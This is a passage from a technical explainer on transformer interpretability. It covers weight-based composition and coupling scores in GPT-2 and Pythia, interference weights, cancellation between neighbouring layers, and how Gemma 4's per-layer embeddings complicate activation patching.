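The largest omission is the MLPs, which hold about two-thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer. Part of the method still applies to them. In a one-layer model, the inputs to the neurons expand into paths just as the logits do:

$$W_{in} W_E \;+\; \sum_h A^h \otimes \big(W_{in} W_{OV}^h W_E\big) .$$

On the input side, multiplying the weights along a path shows which tokens excite or inhibit each neuron, either directly or through a head. On the output side, $W_U W_{out}$ shows how each neuron in the last MLP affects the logits. Researchers can't multiply the weights all the way through because of the nonlinear function between the two sides, so they have to work out what each neuron responds to. Elhage and colleagues had little success with this and call it a major weakness of their work. Many heads also interact with MLPs, so they estimate that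 attention-only analysis can explain less than the third of the parameters that lie outside the MLPs.

Elhage and colleagues also leave out biases and normalisation. A model without biases can reproduce their effect with a stream dimension that always equals one, but normalisation's variable scale makes it hard to compare contributions from paths that pass through different sets of layers. They study models with at most two layers, and their detailed results on composition come from a single model, chosen partly because its structure looked simple before they found the software error. V-composition had little effect in that model, but the number of possible virtual heads rises steeply with depth, and they speculate that larger models use them more. They report that large models contain many induction heads, built from K-composition with a previous-token head, as in the small model.

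A further assumption was hardly worth stating in 2021, because standard transformers all satisfy it: token identity enters the model once, at the bottom. Every path in the expansions above therefore begins with $W_E$. Suppose instead that a two-layer model looks up a second vector for each token, in a table $E'$, and adds it to the stream between the layers. The expansion gains the terms

$$\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U E' \;+\; \sum_{h_2} A^{h_2} \otimes \big(W_U W_{OV}^{h_2} E'\big) .$$

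With 12 heads, this adds 13 paths to the original 169. The direct path from a token to the logits becomes $W_U(W_E + E')$, and the queries and keys of the second layer contain token information that no first-layer component could read, move or delete. The model is still a sum of paths, and one can compute the new terms from the weights like the old ones. If a gate scales the looked-up vector, the new terms also contain a factor that changes with the text, and the model becomes linear only when one freezes both the attention patterns and the gate.

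## Mapping the channels of whole models: GPT-2 and Pythia

GPT-2 Small has the same stream width and number of heads per layer as most of the models Elhage and colleagues studied, but it has 12 layers, each with an MLP. Path expansion is impractical at this size. Even without the MLPs, each layer contributes 13 terms (the identity and 12 heads), so the full product contains $13^{12}$ paths, or about 23 trillion. Researchers analyzing a full-size model from its weights therefore score connections between pairs of components instead of listing paths.

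### Narrow channels between known heads

*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) starts from a circuit that other researchers had already traced by hand in GPT-2 Small. The circuit completes prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Duplicate-token heads mark the second "John" as a repeat. Inhibition heads read this mark and write a signal that makes later mover heads attend less to "John", so they attend to "Mary" instead and copy it to the output. Because these connections were known, they made a good test for a weight-based score. But the ordinary composition score didn't reliably rank heads known to interact above random pairs.

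Merullo and colleagues suspected that a head uses only one or two of its 64 dimensions for a given message, and that the rest drown it out. The singular value decomposition separates the dimensions by writing a head's matrix as a sum:

$$W_{OV} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} s_i\, u_i v_i^\top .$$

Each term reads one direction $v_i$ from the stream and writes one direction $u_i$, with strength $s_i$. Scoring each term separately made the known connections stand out. In one layer 8 inhibition head, a single term scored five standard deviations above the average of the head's terms when paired with the mover head. The results were similar for the other inhibition heads, and a duplicate-token head connected to them mainly through two of its terms.

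Removing the best-scoring term from one inhibition head's weights usually lowered the mover head's preference for the right name by 7–14%. Merullo and colleagues also replaced an inhibition head's entire output with a vector along its one-dimensional channel and varied the vector's length and sign. At one end of the range, the mover head attended less to the first name in the text, and at the other end, less to the second, whichever names these were. The channel therefore seems to carry a position in a list. When they swapped only these directions between matched prompts, the logit difference between the two names shrank by 97.5%, nearly to a tie, and the model changed its answer in 35% of cases.

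A channel this narrow has limited capacity. In another task, the model saw a list of objects, then the same list with one object missing, and had to name the missing one. Three of the inhibition directions form a space whose regions point the mover head to different places in the list. At around nine or ten objects, these regions become small and break up. Setting the three values by hand according to the position of the right answer raised accuracy on three-object lists from 64% to 86%. On eight-object lists it raised accuracy to about 51%, roughly what the unaltered model achieves on four-object lists. The channel's limited capacity therefore accounts for part of the model's trouble with long lists.

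The narrow channels all involved queries or values. For K-composition, Merullo and colleagues examined a previous-token head in layer 4 and an induction head in layer 5, but no term stood out. This may be because an induction head has to compare token identities, which takes many more directions than choosing between "first" and "second".

### Scoring every pair

Richard Zhe Wang's *The Communication Map of a Transformer* scores every possible connection without first choosing a behaviour, then looks for known circuits. The map covers seven models: three sizes of GPT-2, the similar GPT-Neo-125M, and three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published checkpoints from training. The largest of the seven has 6.9 billion parameters.

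Wang's coupling coefficient $C$ has the same formula as the composition score, but the reader's matrix $R$ and the writer's matrix $W$ can belong to any two components. Between two neurons, $C$ is the absolute cosine between the direction the first writes and the direction the second reads. The embedding matrix counts as a writer, as does the position embedding if the model has one, and the unembedding counts as a reader. None of the seven models looks up token vectors again at later layers, so the embedding is the only writer that depends on token identity alone. A model with such a lookup would need an additional writer for each layer's table, and the score would not measure how much of each vector a gate lets through.

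The coefficient has a simple geometric meaning. Decompose both matrices into singular directions. Let $p_k$ be the share of the reader's total squared weight that lies on its $k$-th input direction, $q_\ell$ the share of the writer's that lies on its $\ell$-th output direction, and $\theta_{k\ell}$ the angle between the two. Then

$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\, q_\ell \cos^2\theta_{k\ell} .$$

In the four-dimensional example from the previous section, the reader gives equal weight to the first two coordinates, so $p = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. Writer B puts a third of its squared weight on the first coordinate and two-thirds on a direction halfway between the second and the fourth. The squared cosines that aren't zero are 1 and ½, and

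$$C^2 = \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13\cdot 1 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12 = \tfrac13 ,$$

which gives the 0.58 calculated earlier.

The chance level follows almost at once. If one component's directions are rotated at random, each of them has squared cosines with the $d$ axes of the stream that add up to 1, so any one of these averages $1/d$. Since $C^2$ is a weighted average of squared cosines, with weights that add up to 1,

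$$\mathbb{E}[C^2] = \frac{1}{d} .$$

This is exact for any pair of components. With $d = 768$ it is about 0.0013, the square of the 0.036 baseline given earlier for the composition score. In Pythia-6.9B, where $d$ is 4,096, it is about 0.00024.

How far $C^2$ scatters around this level depends on how evenly the two components spread their weight. Wang gives an exact variance, which in terms of the shares above is

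$$\mathrm{Var}[C^2] = \frac{2}{(d-1)(d+2)} \Big(\sum_k p_k^2 - \frac1d\Big)\Big(\sum_\ell q_\ell^2 - \frac1d\Big) .$$

The z-score of a pair, $z = (C^2 - 1/d)\,/\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[C^2]}$, is the number of standard deviations by which its $C^2$ differs from $1/d$, the mean for random orientations.

Normalisation complicates this only slightly. Wang merges its fixed parts into the weights, and the remaining scale multiplies everything a component reads at a position, so it doesn't change which writers rank highest for a given reader. The rotary embeddings of the Pythia models are a bigger problem. Wang's formulas for Q- and K-composition leave out the rotation, so these scores strictly describe only a token attending to its own position. Merullo and colleagues cited this rotation as their reason for not calculating query and key scores in rotary models.

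### How far trained weights are from chance

GPT-2 Small has about 633 million eligible pairs, of which 623 million are between two neurons. Pythia-6.9B has 134 billion eligible pairs. Wang works with products of the small per-head factors instead of forming the large product matrices, so mapping the whole model takes 15 seconds for GPT-2 Small and 11 minutes for Pythia-6.9B on one consumer graphics card.

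Averaged over the three kinds of composition, 70–89% of the head pairs in each model lie at least two standard deviations from chance. For four of the models, the table splits this percentage into pairs above chance and pairs below it.

| Model | Pairs scored | K-composition, above / below | Q-composition, above / below | V-composition, above / below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 633 million | 55% / 34% | 61% / 27% | 25% / 65% |
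| GPT-2 Large | 16.8 billion | 63% / 23% | 70% / 15% | 32% / 51% |
| Pythia-160m | 633 million | 50% / 27% | 65% / 16% | 21% / 63% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 134 billion | 84% / 4% | 50% / 10% | 31% / 50% |

Pairs below the range, which Wang calls avoidant, write to and read from subspaces closer to perpendicular than chance would produce. They make up at least half of all V-composition pairs in every mapped model, which is consistent with the small role V-composition played in the two-layer model of 2021. It is still unclear why training pushes these subspaces apart.

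The pattern comes from training. In randomly initialised models, only 2–3% of pairs fall on either side of the range, as expected by chance. After 1,000 training steps, 61% of K-composition pairs in Pythia-160m were above the range and none were below it. Avoidant K-composition pairs appeared between steps 1,000 and 4,000 and reached 27% by the end of training.

A coupling can differ reliably from chance and still be weak. For one pair of heads in GPT-2 Small, Wang reports a z-score of 15.7 and notes that the score would be −36 if the two subspaces didn't overlap at all. The chance level is thus 36 standard deviations above zero, and 15.7 more put $C^2$ at about 1.44 times chance, so $C$ is 0.043, compared with 0.036 at chance. The median z-score among the K-composition pairs above the range is 16, so many of the pairs Wang calls "super-coupled" may exceed chance by a similarly modest amount.

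For this reason Wang uses a stricter standard to decide which connections to draw. He compares each pair of heads with other pairs of the same kind that are the same number of layers apart, and keeps only the outliers, with an expected false-discovery rate of at most 5%. In GPT-2 Small, 1,051 of 28,512 candidate connections between heads pass. Heads in distant layers are more likely to be linked, with about 6% of pairs connected in neighbouring layers and 11–14% connected when they are seven or more layers apart.

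Most neuron pairs have cosines typical of random directions, but a few are far outside that range. In GPT-2 Small, 2,066 pairs have an absolute cosine of at least 0.5, whereas random directions would produce essentially none. On ordinary text, the activations of these pairs have a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs, so the model appears to use the strongest neuron connections.

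The map also shows that late layers in GPT-2 Small still read the token embedding directly. For pairs of a neuron and the embedding, the share above the range exceeds the share below it by 8 percentage points in layer 0 and by 88 in layer 11. Token identity is evidently useful in late layers, and in these models the residual stream has to carry it there.

### A community of heads

An algorithm that groups strongly connected heads divides GPT-2 Small's head map into five communities, each spanning at least eight of the 12 layers. One community of 30 heads contains all five of the model's strongest induction heads and two of its three best-known mover heads. For all five induction heads, the writer with the highest K-composition score is the layer 4 previous-token head that Merullo and colleagues had examined. The plain score therefore ranked this connection correctly even though the decomposition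 did not reveal it, as expected if the connection is spread over many directions.

To test whether the community matters, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. The first block is unpredictable, but the model can predict the second by copying. In GPT-2 Small, the average loss falls from 12.6 nats on the first block to 0.2 on the second, a difference of 12.4 that Wang calls the induction gain. (A nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms. Each additional nat divides the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the right tokens by about 2.7.) He then froze heads at their average output.

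| Heads frozen in GPT-2 Small | Number | Share of induction gain lost |
|---|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% |
| Previous-token head in layer 4 | 1 | 1.9% |
| The other heads in the community | 24 | 13.5% |
| Community without the induction heads | 25 | 72.9% |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% |

Random sets of 30 heads with the same number in each layer removed a median of 1.9%. Freezing the previous-token head alone has almost no effect, and freezing the 24 others does no more damage than freezing some random sets of that size, but freezing all 25 removes most of the ability to copy. This suggests that heads in the community can substitute for one another, so a researcher who ablates heads one at a time would underestimate most of them.

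The result is just as convincing in GPT-2 Medium, where the community removes 93.4% and random sets remove about 2%, but it is less clear in some of the other models. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains 443 of the 1,024 heads, which leaves too few others for a proper layer-by-layer comparison, although the same number of heads from outside the community removes only 2.9%. In GPT-Neo-125M, sets from outside the community remove 63.5%, and Wang doesn't count that model as evidence. He tested only the community whose function he already knew, so the other four in GPT-2 Small have no established role. Yamagiwa and colleagues could assign one of seven known roles to only 36 of that model's 144 heads.

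### Deleting two dimensions

Wang also combined all the couplings to find directions that many heads share. Let $X$ stand in turn for the query, key, value and output matrix of every head, and for the embedding and unembedding matrices, each arranged so that its columns lie in the stream. The pooled matrix is

$$S = \sum_X \frac{X X^\top}{\lVert X \rVert_F^2} .$$

For a direction $v$ of length 1, $v^\top S v$ is the total squared coupling between $v$ and all these matrices, so the eigenvectors of $S$ with the largest eigenvalues are the most widely used directions. From the top ten, Wang selected the two that carry the most positional information relative to token information, because an induction head has to track which token came before which. He removed both directions from the stream before every layer and before the unembedding. The table compares this with removing the two directions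 in which the middle-layer stream varies most on ordinary text.

| Model | Induction gain lost, Wang's directions | Rise in loss on ordinary text (nats) | Induction gain lost, largest-variance directions | Rise in loss on ordinary text (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 92.3% | 1.6 | 87.4% | 7.0 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 82.5% | 3.4 | 88.5% | 7.7 |
| GPT-2 Large | 81.8% | 1.3 | 86.6% | 3.4 |
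| Pythia-160m | 95.8% | 8.1 | 42.0% | 3.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% | 9.7 | 78.0% | 7.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% | 8.6 | 84.5% | 8.2 |

Deleting two random directions removed at most 3% of the gain. Such heavy dependence on two particular directions is striking in a model with a 4,096-dimensional stream, but those directions may not be specific to induction. In the Pythia models, deleting them raises the loss on ordinary text by 8 to 10 nats. A model that guessed evenly among 50,000 tokens would have a loss of only 10.8, so the deletion leaves little of any ability, including induction. The evidence for specificity is better in GPT-2 Small and Large, where the loss on the first, unpredictable block hardly changes. Even there, the loss on ordinary text rises by 1.3 to 1.6 nats, which means the right token gets about a quarter or a fifth of its former probability. The Pythia result also doesn't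 come from weights alone, because these models have no position embedding matrix and Wang estimated the positional directions from the stream's average state at each position.

### Superposition and interference weights

GPT-2 Small has 36,864 neurons, or 48 for each of the 768 dimensions of its stream. The heads add another 9,216 dimensions of output. Only 768 directions can be at right angles to one another, so the neurons and head dimensions cannot all have a direction to themselves. But the stream can hold a vast number of directions that are nearly at right angles. Using these to represent more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

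Superposition works as long as few features are active at once. Two random directions in a 768-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.036. If a component reads one feature while 100 unrelated features of the same strength are active, their overlaps have random signs and add up to noise of about $0.036 \times \sqrt{100}$, or 0.36, compared with a signal of 1. With 36,864 active features, the noise would be about 7.

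The same crowding affects virtual weights. If two features have slightly overlapping directions, the weights contain a connection between them whether or not it is useful. In the Anthropic study *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call such a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional stream, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and no normalisation. To make the MLP readable, they replaced it with a transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the MLP's output from 4,096 features, few of which are active at a time. The model's 2.9 million parameters expanded into about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits.

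One example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model must predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" favours "utions". That continuation never occurs in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse. Other paths outweigh it, and the model still predicts "E".

Since size alone is a poor guide, Turner and colleagues measured two other properties. A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in loss when one removes it. This is the most direct test but an expensive one. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much it changes the output distribution in either direction,

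$$\tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big] ,$$

where $a$ is the weight's contribution to each logit and $p$ the model's output probabilities. Suppose a weight adds 3 to one token's logit. If that token has a probability of 0.3, the expression comes to about 0.95. If its probability is 0.0001, it comes to about 0.00045, some 2,000 times less. A large weight towards a token that is never plausible in context therefore has almost no effect. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about three orders of magnitude less effective than the most effective weights from "IN".

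Removing the least effective 70% of all virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Almost all of the most effective weights were helpful, while the middle of the range was a mix of helpful and harmful ones. Large weights can be informative. For example, one feature that responds to Chinese text had its largest weights on the bytes that begin Chinese characters. But many small effects remain after filtering, and about 48% of a random sample of weights had positive average helpfulness. Turner and colleagues conclude that removing interference isn't enough to make the model sparse in this basis, and suspect that a better choice of features would help.

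A map of couplings supports only limited conclusions. The coefficient, like the composition score, measures what a connection can carry, and Wang describes his map as one of potential connectivity. Only the correlated neurons and the ablations link it to actual use. Potential and actual use may also differ widely in large models. Turner and colleagues recall that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, many virtual weights went unused over millions of tokens because the two features they connect were never active together.

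### Layers that cancel earlier writes

One way to cope with a crowded stream is to delete what is no longer needed. The 2021 study had suggested that some components do this as a kind of memory management, but on limited evidence. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in a four-layer model with a 512-dimensional stream. To track a component's output $b$ through the stream $x$, they calculated

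$$\frac{x \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2} ,$$

which is 1 if the output is fully present and 0 if it has gone. For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 until the third layer, where six of the eight heads together wrote the negative of about 91% of its output. When Janiak and colleagues hid the first head's output from the value inputs of these heads, most of the deletion stopped, so the later heads were reacting to the earlier one.

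Direct logit attribution can be misleading when later heads delete an earlier head's output. For the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the first-layer head appeared by this method to raise "bottom" over "top". It still appeared to do so when Janiak and colleagues gave the head unrelated text as input. The head's output happens to point towards "bottom" whatever the text, and later heads mostly remove it. These results concern one head in one small model.

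*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found cancellation on a much larger scale. Patrawala and colleagues treated everything a layer adds to the stream as one vector and measured the cosine similarity between every pair of layers, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. If layers add new information or reinforce what is there, the cosines should be around zero or positive. That was broadly true for layers further apart, but the cosine between neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2 and in some cases reached −0.4. The pattern appears in five of the seven model families they examined (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2) but not in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. They suggest the absence may be related to dropout (randomly setting values to zero during training), but they didn't test the idea.

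A cosine of −0.2 between two layers' outputs means that the second layer partly cancels the first. If the two outputs have equal length, the second removes a fifth of the first, and the rest of the second output is orthogonal to the first. That is still far more cancellation than chance would produce in a 4,096-dimensional stream, where the cosine between two random vectors typically has a magnitude of about 0.016.

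The correction develops during pretraining. In OLMo 7B it was absent after 5% of training, visible in the middle layers after 21%, and grew from there. To test whether a layer responds to the one before it, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the earlier layer's contribution to the next layer's input by factors between 0 and 2. The next layer's opposition increased almost linearly with the size of the contribution. They also approximated the next layer by a linear map and examined how it treats 50 directions in the earlier contribution. These directions account for at least 15% of the contribution's variance and most of the part that could be assigned to single directions. The next layer was selective among these directions, cancelling some almost completely and strengthening others by about half.

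The correction comes mostly from the very next layer, which memory management doesn't explain well. If the purpose were to free space, we would expect a layer's output to remain until several later layers had used it. Patrawala and colleagues propose instead that a layer writes several candidate features and the next one, with more context from its attention heads, removes the wrong ones. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, one layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only "million". The proposal fits their finding that corrections are more frequent later in the text, where there is more context, but they didn't test it directly.

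Wang's map can't show such corrections because the coupling coefficient has no sign. A component that cancels what it reads scores the same as one that amplifies it. Among the models he mapped, GPT-2 lacks the neighbouring-layer pattern, and Patrawala and colleagues didn't examine Pythia or GPT-Neo. In a model such as Llama 3, a strong coupling between a writer in layer 5 and a reader in layer 12 would need more checking, because layer 6 may already have removed part of what the writer added.

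## Per-layer embeddings in Gemma 3n and Gemma 4

In GPT-2 Small, token identity reaches the late layers only through the residual stream. Google's Gemma 3n and the two smallest Gemma 4 models, E2B and E4B, also give each layer its own small vector for each token, called a per-layer embedding (PLE). Google has released the weights of these models, so interpretability researchers can already encounter this side pathway.

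### From the table to the stream

The Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives the size of the PLE table but no equations. A note on a change to Hugging Face's Transformers library, which contains the models' public code, describes the system as "complex and underdocumented" and therefore hard for other programmers to implement correctly (displayed in SemanticDiff, *Add docstrings for Per-Layer Embeddings (PLE) pipeline*). Other descriptions conflict on the length of each vector. *Gemma 4 E2B & Per-Layer Embeddings (PLE)* (tikikun) gives 305 entries, while *Extreme Compression of Per-Layer Embeddings via Cross-Layer Latent Vector Quantization* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives 256.

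The parameter counts settle the matter. E4B has 42 layers and a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, and

$$262{,}144 \times 42 \times 256 \approx 2.82 \text{ billion},$$

which is the number of extra embedding parameters in the technical report. For E2B, with 35 layers, a width of 256 gives 2.35 billion, close to the reported 2.34 billion. A width of 305 would give 2.80 billion.

For the rest of the computation, Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2026), in *EmbeddingGemma 2*, provide Google's own equations for the gate and everything after it, in a model adapted from Gemma 4. The Transformers note and the code that tikikun reproduces cover the earlier steps. For token $t$ at position $i$, layer $\ell$ receives its addition as follows:

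1. **Lookup.** The model fetches the token's row of the PLE table. The row packs the vectors for all layers together, so in E4B it has 42 × 256 = 10,752 entries. The model multiplies it by $\sqrt{256} = 16$ and cuts it into one slice per layer, $e^{\ell}[t]$.
2. **Projection of the main embedding.** A learned matrix $P^{\ell}$ maps the ordinary embedding $E[t]$, which has 1,536 entries in E2B and 2,560 in E4B, to 256 entries. RMSNorm then normalises the result.
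3. **Combination.** The model adds the two vectors and scales the sum:

$$c^{\ell}[t] = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\Big( e^{\ell}[t] + \mathrm{norm}\big(P^{\ell} E[t]\big) \Big).$$

4. **Gate.** The layer's attention block and MLP run as usual and add their outputs to the stream. A matrix $G^{\ell}$ maps the resulting state $\tilde x_i^{\ell}$ to 256 numbers, and the nonlinear function GELU turns these into gate values, $g_i^{\ell} = \mathrm{GELU}(G^{\ell} \tilde x_i^{\ell})$.
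5. **Product.** The model multiplies the gate and the vector $c^{\ell}[t]$ entry by entry.
6. **Projection and normalisation.** A matrix $U^{\ell}$ maps the product back to the width of the stream, and RMSNorm normalises it:

$$z_i^{\ell} = \mathrm{norm}\big( U^{\ell} ( g_i^{\ell} \odot c^{\ell}[t_i] ) \big).$$

7. **Addition.** The stream that leaves the layer is $x_i^{\ell} = \tilde x_i^{\ell} + z_i^{\ell}$.

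Raschka's *Per-Layer Embeddings* describes the same order for Gemma 4, with the addition at the end of the block. The code of llama.cpp, a program for running models locally, has gate and projection matrices of matching shapes, as shown on the package site Hex. The Facebook Research documentation instead mentions only the projection of the main embedding, describes the gate as a sigmoid, and lists PLE as a feature of E4B alone. The technical report attributes PLE to both small models and counts the table's parameters in each, so the Facebook Research description is at least incomplete.

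These equations fit Gemma 4 more closely than Gemma 3n. Gemma 3n also uses 256 entries per layer, but its default configuration keeps four versions of the residual stream at each position.

### What the token fixes and what the context changes

For text, the content $c^{\ell}[t]$ depends only on the token's identity, not its context. Like the lookup, the second ingredient is context-free, because it is a projection of the embedding that enters the first layer, before attention has moved information between positions. The Transformers note nevertheless calls this projection "context-aware". A researcher could compute $c^{\ell}[t]$ once for the whole vocabulary and treat the result as the effective table.

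The gate makes the result depend on context, because it depends on the stream after attention has run. It has a separate value for each of the 256 entries, so it can change the vector's direction as well as its length. GELU leaves clearly positive inputs almost unchanged and maps clearly negative ones to almost zero, so the same token can contribute mainly its first entry in one text and mainly its second in another. For example, if the content has just two entries, (2, 1), gate inputs of (2, −2) give a product of about (3.9, −0.05), while gate inputs of (−2, 2) give about (−0.09, 1.95).

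The normalisation in step 6 limits the gate's effect. If the context halves all 256 gate values, the product is half as long, but RMSNorm restores its length and the write to the stream stays the same. The gate therefore controls the relative weights of the entries but can't shrink the whole addition, except when the product is so close to zero that the small constant in the normalisation's denominator matters. Every layer adds a vector of roughly the size set by its learned normalisation weights, whether or not the token's identity is useful there.

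The gate also reads the stream without normalising it first, at least in Google's published equations. It therefore responds to the stream's length as well as its direction, while attention heads and MLPs respond only to direction. If removing an earlier write shortens the stream, the mixture that a later layer lets in can change even when the stream's direction stays the same.

### Why Google uses a table

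Unlike the layers' matrices, which the device uses for every token, the PLE table doesn't have to be in fast memory, because a row is needed only when its token occurs. At 16-bit precision, E4B reads about 21 kilobytes (10,752 numbers) per token from a 5.64-gigabyte table. The token is known before the first layer runs, so the device can fetch the row for all layers at once.

A conference talk on the models, summarised by AI Engineer (2026), described keeping the tables in flash memory instead of the graphics processor's memory. The name E2B reflects this, since the model has about 5 billion parameters but "effectively" 2.3 billion without the table. The technical report lists a memory footprint of 4.6 gigabytes for E2B in 16-bit precision, which is what 2.3 billion parameters take at two bytes each. The table would add another 4.7 gigabytes.

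Measurements by Liu and colleagues suggest that keeping the embedding table in main memory adds little delay during generation. Fetching one token's vectors for all 42 layers took 27 microseconds from main memory and 18 from the graphics card. The delay is larger for long prompts, since fetching the vectors for 8,192 tokens at once took 18.6 milliseconds from main memory and 0.4 from the card. How much graphics card memory this saves also depends on the software. In their experiments, the serving program vLLM loaded the table onto the card, and E2B's weights then took up 9.89 GiB.

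Besides the lookup, PLE needs the matrices $P^{\ell}$, $G^{\ell}$ and $U^{\ell}$. In E4B these have about 83 million entries in total, compared with 3.94 billion parameters in the model's other matrices. PLE therefore gives a small model more capacity with little extra computation. It is unclear how much this improves quality, because the technical report doesn't compare Gemma 4 with a model trained without the table.

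### Image and audio positions

E2B and E4B also accept images and sound. An encoder turns these into "soft tokens", vectors that enter the stream in place of token embeddings. Soft tokens aren't in the vocabulary, so the table has no rows for them. Any row that the code fetches at such a position has to be a placeholder that doesn't depend on the content of the image or sound. Schechter Vera and colleagues make the related point that the table gives non-text inputs no direct signal.

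The technical report doesn't cover this case, but the projection in step 2 takes whatever vector enters the stream at that position, so it can supply content specific to the image rather than fixed by a token's identity. In the vision encoder's attention layers, every part of the image can attend to every other part, so a soft token may already contain information from the whole image, but it contains nothing from the prompt's text. At image positions, $c^{\ell}$ is therefore independent of the surrounding text, but not context-free in the way it is for words.

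### The sum with one more term per layer

The stream remains an exact sum. With $a_i^{k}$ for everything the attention block of layer $k$ adds and $m_i^{k}$ for the MLP's output, it is

$$x_i^{\ell} = E[t_i] + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \big( a_i^{k} + m_i^{k} + z_i^{k} \big).$$

The new term $z_i^{k}$ adds 35 writes per position in E2B and 42 in E4B. Direct logit attribution applies to these writes as it does to any other. If the gate and normalisation scale are frozen at their values from the actual run, $z_i^{k}$ is linear in the content, so a researcher can split its effect on a logit between the lookup and the main embedding's projection.

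Two other features of Gemma 4 complicate the decomposition slightly. The models normalise the inputs of the attention block and the MLP, and also normalise their outputs before adding them to the stream, so splitting $a_i^{k}$ into contributions from individual heads requires freezing one more scale. According to the technical report, each block also has a scalar that keeps activations within the range of 16-bit arithmetic. If this scalar multiplies the whole stream, each write reaches the end multiplied by the scalars of its own layer and all later ones. The scalars are fixed, so the rescaled terms still sum to the final stream.

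The larger change is that the streams at all positions, $X^{\ell}$, no longer form a complete intermediate state. The function that turns $X^{\ell}$ into $X^{\ell+1}$ now has a second argument:

$$X^{\ell+1} = F_{\ell+1}\big(X^{\ell},\, t_1, \ldots, t_n\big).$$

Two runs can have identical residual streams after layer $\ell$ and still end in different predictions, because the remaining layers look up embeddings for different tokens. For text, the missing information is the token ID at each position, which determines every remaining lookup and takes only 18 bits, since the vocabulary has $2^{18}$ tokens. Image and audio positions also require the soft token, a vector as wide as the stream.

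In an unaltered run, the stream may well still contain the token's identity, and if a good enough decoder could perhaps recover it from $X^{\ell}$, no information would be missing in that sense. But the later layers always look up the original token, so the failure of completeness is clearest when a researcher changes the stream.

### A patch that mixes two tokens

A toy model has a two-dimensional stream and two tokens, A and B, with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). One later layer adds half of the token's own vector to the stream. The unembedding is the identity, so the two entries of the final stream are the logits of A and B. The model has no gate or normalisation.

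| Run | Stream before the layer | Added by lookup | Final stream | Logit of B minus logit of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (1.5, 0) | −1.5 |
| B | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 1.5) | 1.5 |
| A with B's stream patched in | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 |

In a standard decoder, replacing the whole stream would turn A's run into B's and give (0, 1.5). Here the later layer still looks up A's embedding, so the patch moves the logit difference only from −1.5 to 0.5. That is a change of 2 out of a possible 3, or two-thirds of the effect. A researcher who assumed the stream was complete might look for the missing third in a component that counteracts the patch, but no such component exists.

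If the later layer adds $\alpha$ times the token's vector, the recovered share is $1/(1+\alpha)$. At $\alpha = 1$ the patch recovers half, and the two logits tie. When $\alpha > 1$, A still has the higher logit in the patched model.

With lookups at many layers, the error depends on where researchers patch the stream. Suppose four layers each add a quarter of the token's vector. Patching the stream before the first layer recovers 50% of the effect, and patching after the first, second, third and fourth recovers 62.5%, 75%, 87.5% and 100%. In a standard model, patching the whole stream could not produce a rising curve like this, but patching only one position often does. Researchers usually take such a curve as a sign that the relevant information gathers at that position as the layers work, but in this example the layers compute nothing from the context.

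The gate makes the result harder to predict, because the patched stream determines how much of the wrong token's vector is added. Suppose the later layer adds the token's full vector if the stream favours B and nothing otherwise. A's run then ends at (1, 0) and B's at (0, 2). When B's stream is patched into A's run, the gate opens, the layer looks up A, and the run ends at (1, 1). The patch moves the difference from −1 to 0, while the difference in B's run is 2, so it recovers one-third of the gap. It also makes the model add A's vector, which doesn't happen in A's unpatched run.

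The problem disappears when both prompts have the same token at the patched position. The lookups are then identical, so the patched stream gets the same content as in its original run. In the earlier example about Mary and John, exchanging the names changes the tokens at the name positions, so patching the stream there mixes lookups from the two prompts. Both prompts end in "to", so patching at that position avoids the problem. A patch at several positions needs matching tokens at each of them.

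Where they can't match, the researcher can patch the remaining lookups together with the stream. In the two-token example, this gives the correct result, (0, 1.5). Patching the stream alone tests how much of the behaviour depends on what the stream carried up to that layer, while patching both tests whether the combined state is sufficient. Reporting the stream-only patch is fine as long as the reader knows that the lookups were not patched.

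### How much E4B relies on the table

How much this matters depends on how much the trained models use their tables. Liu and colleagues studied this while compressing the table, which holds 35.2% of E4B's parameters and 45.8% of E2B's. For each layer of E4B, they replaced every token's vector with the average over the whole vocabulary, so the layer received the same vector whatever the token was. They left the rest of the model unchanged.

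| Benchmark | Kind of task | Original table | Layer averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | everyday physical reasoning | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| MMLU-Redux | exam questions | 78.9% | 67.4% |
| InfographicVQA | questions about images | 69.7% | 49.3% |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 92.9% | 43.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | advanced science questions | 56.9% | 23.0% |
| IFBench | following instructions | 44.0% | 6.7% |
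| AIME 2026 | competition mathematics | 45.8% | 0.0% |

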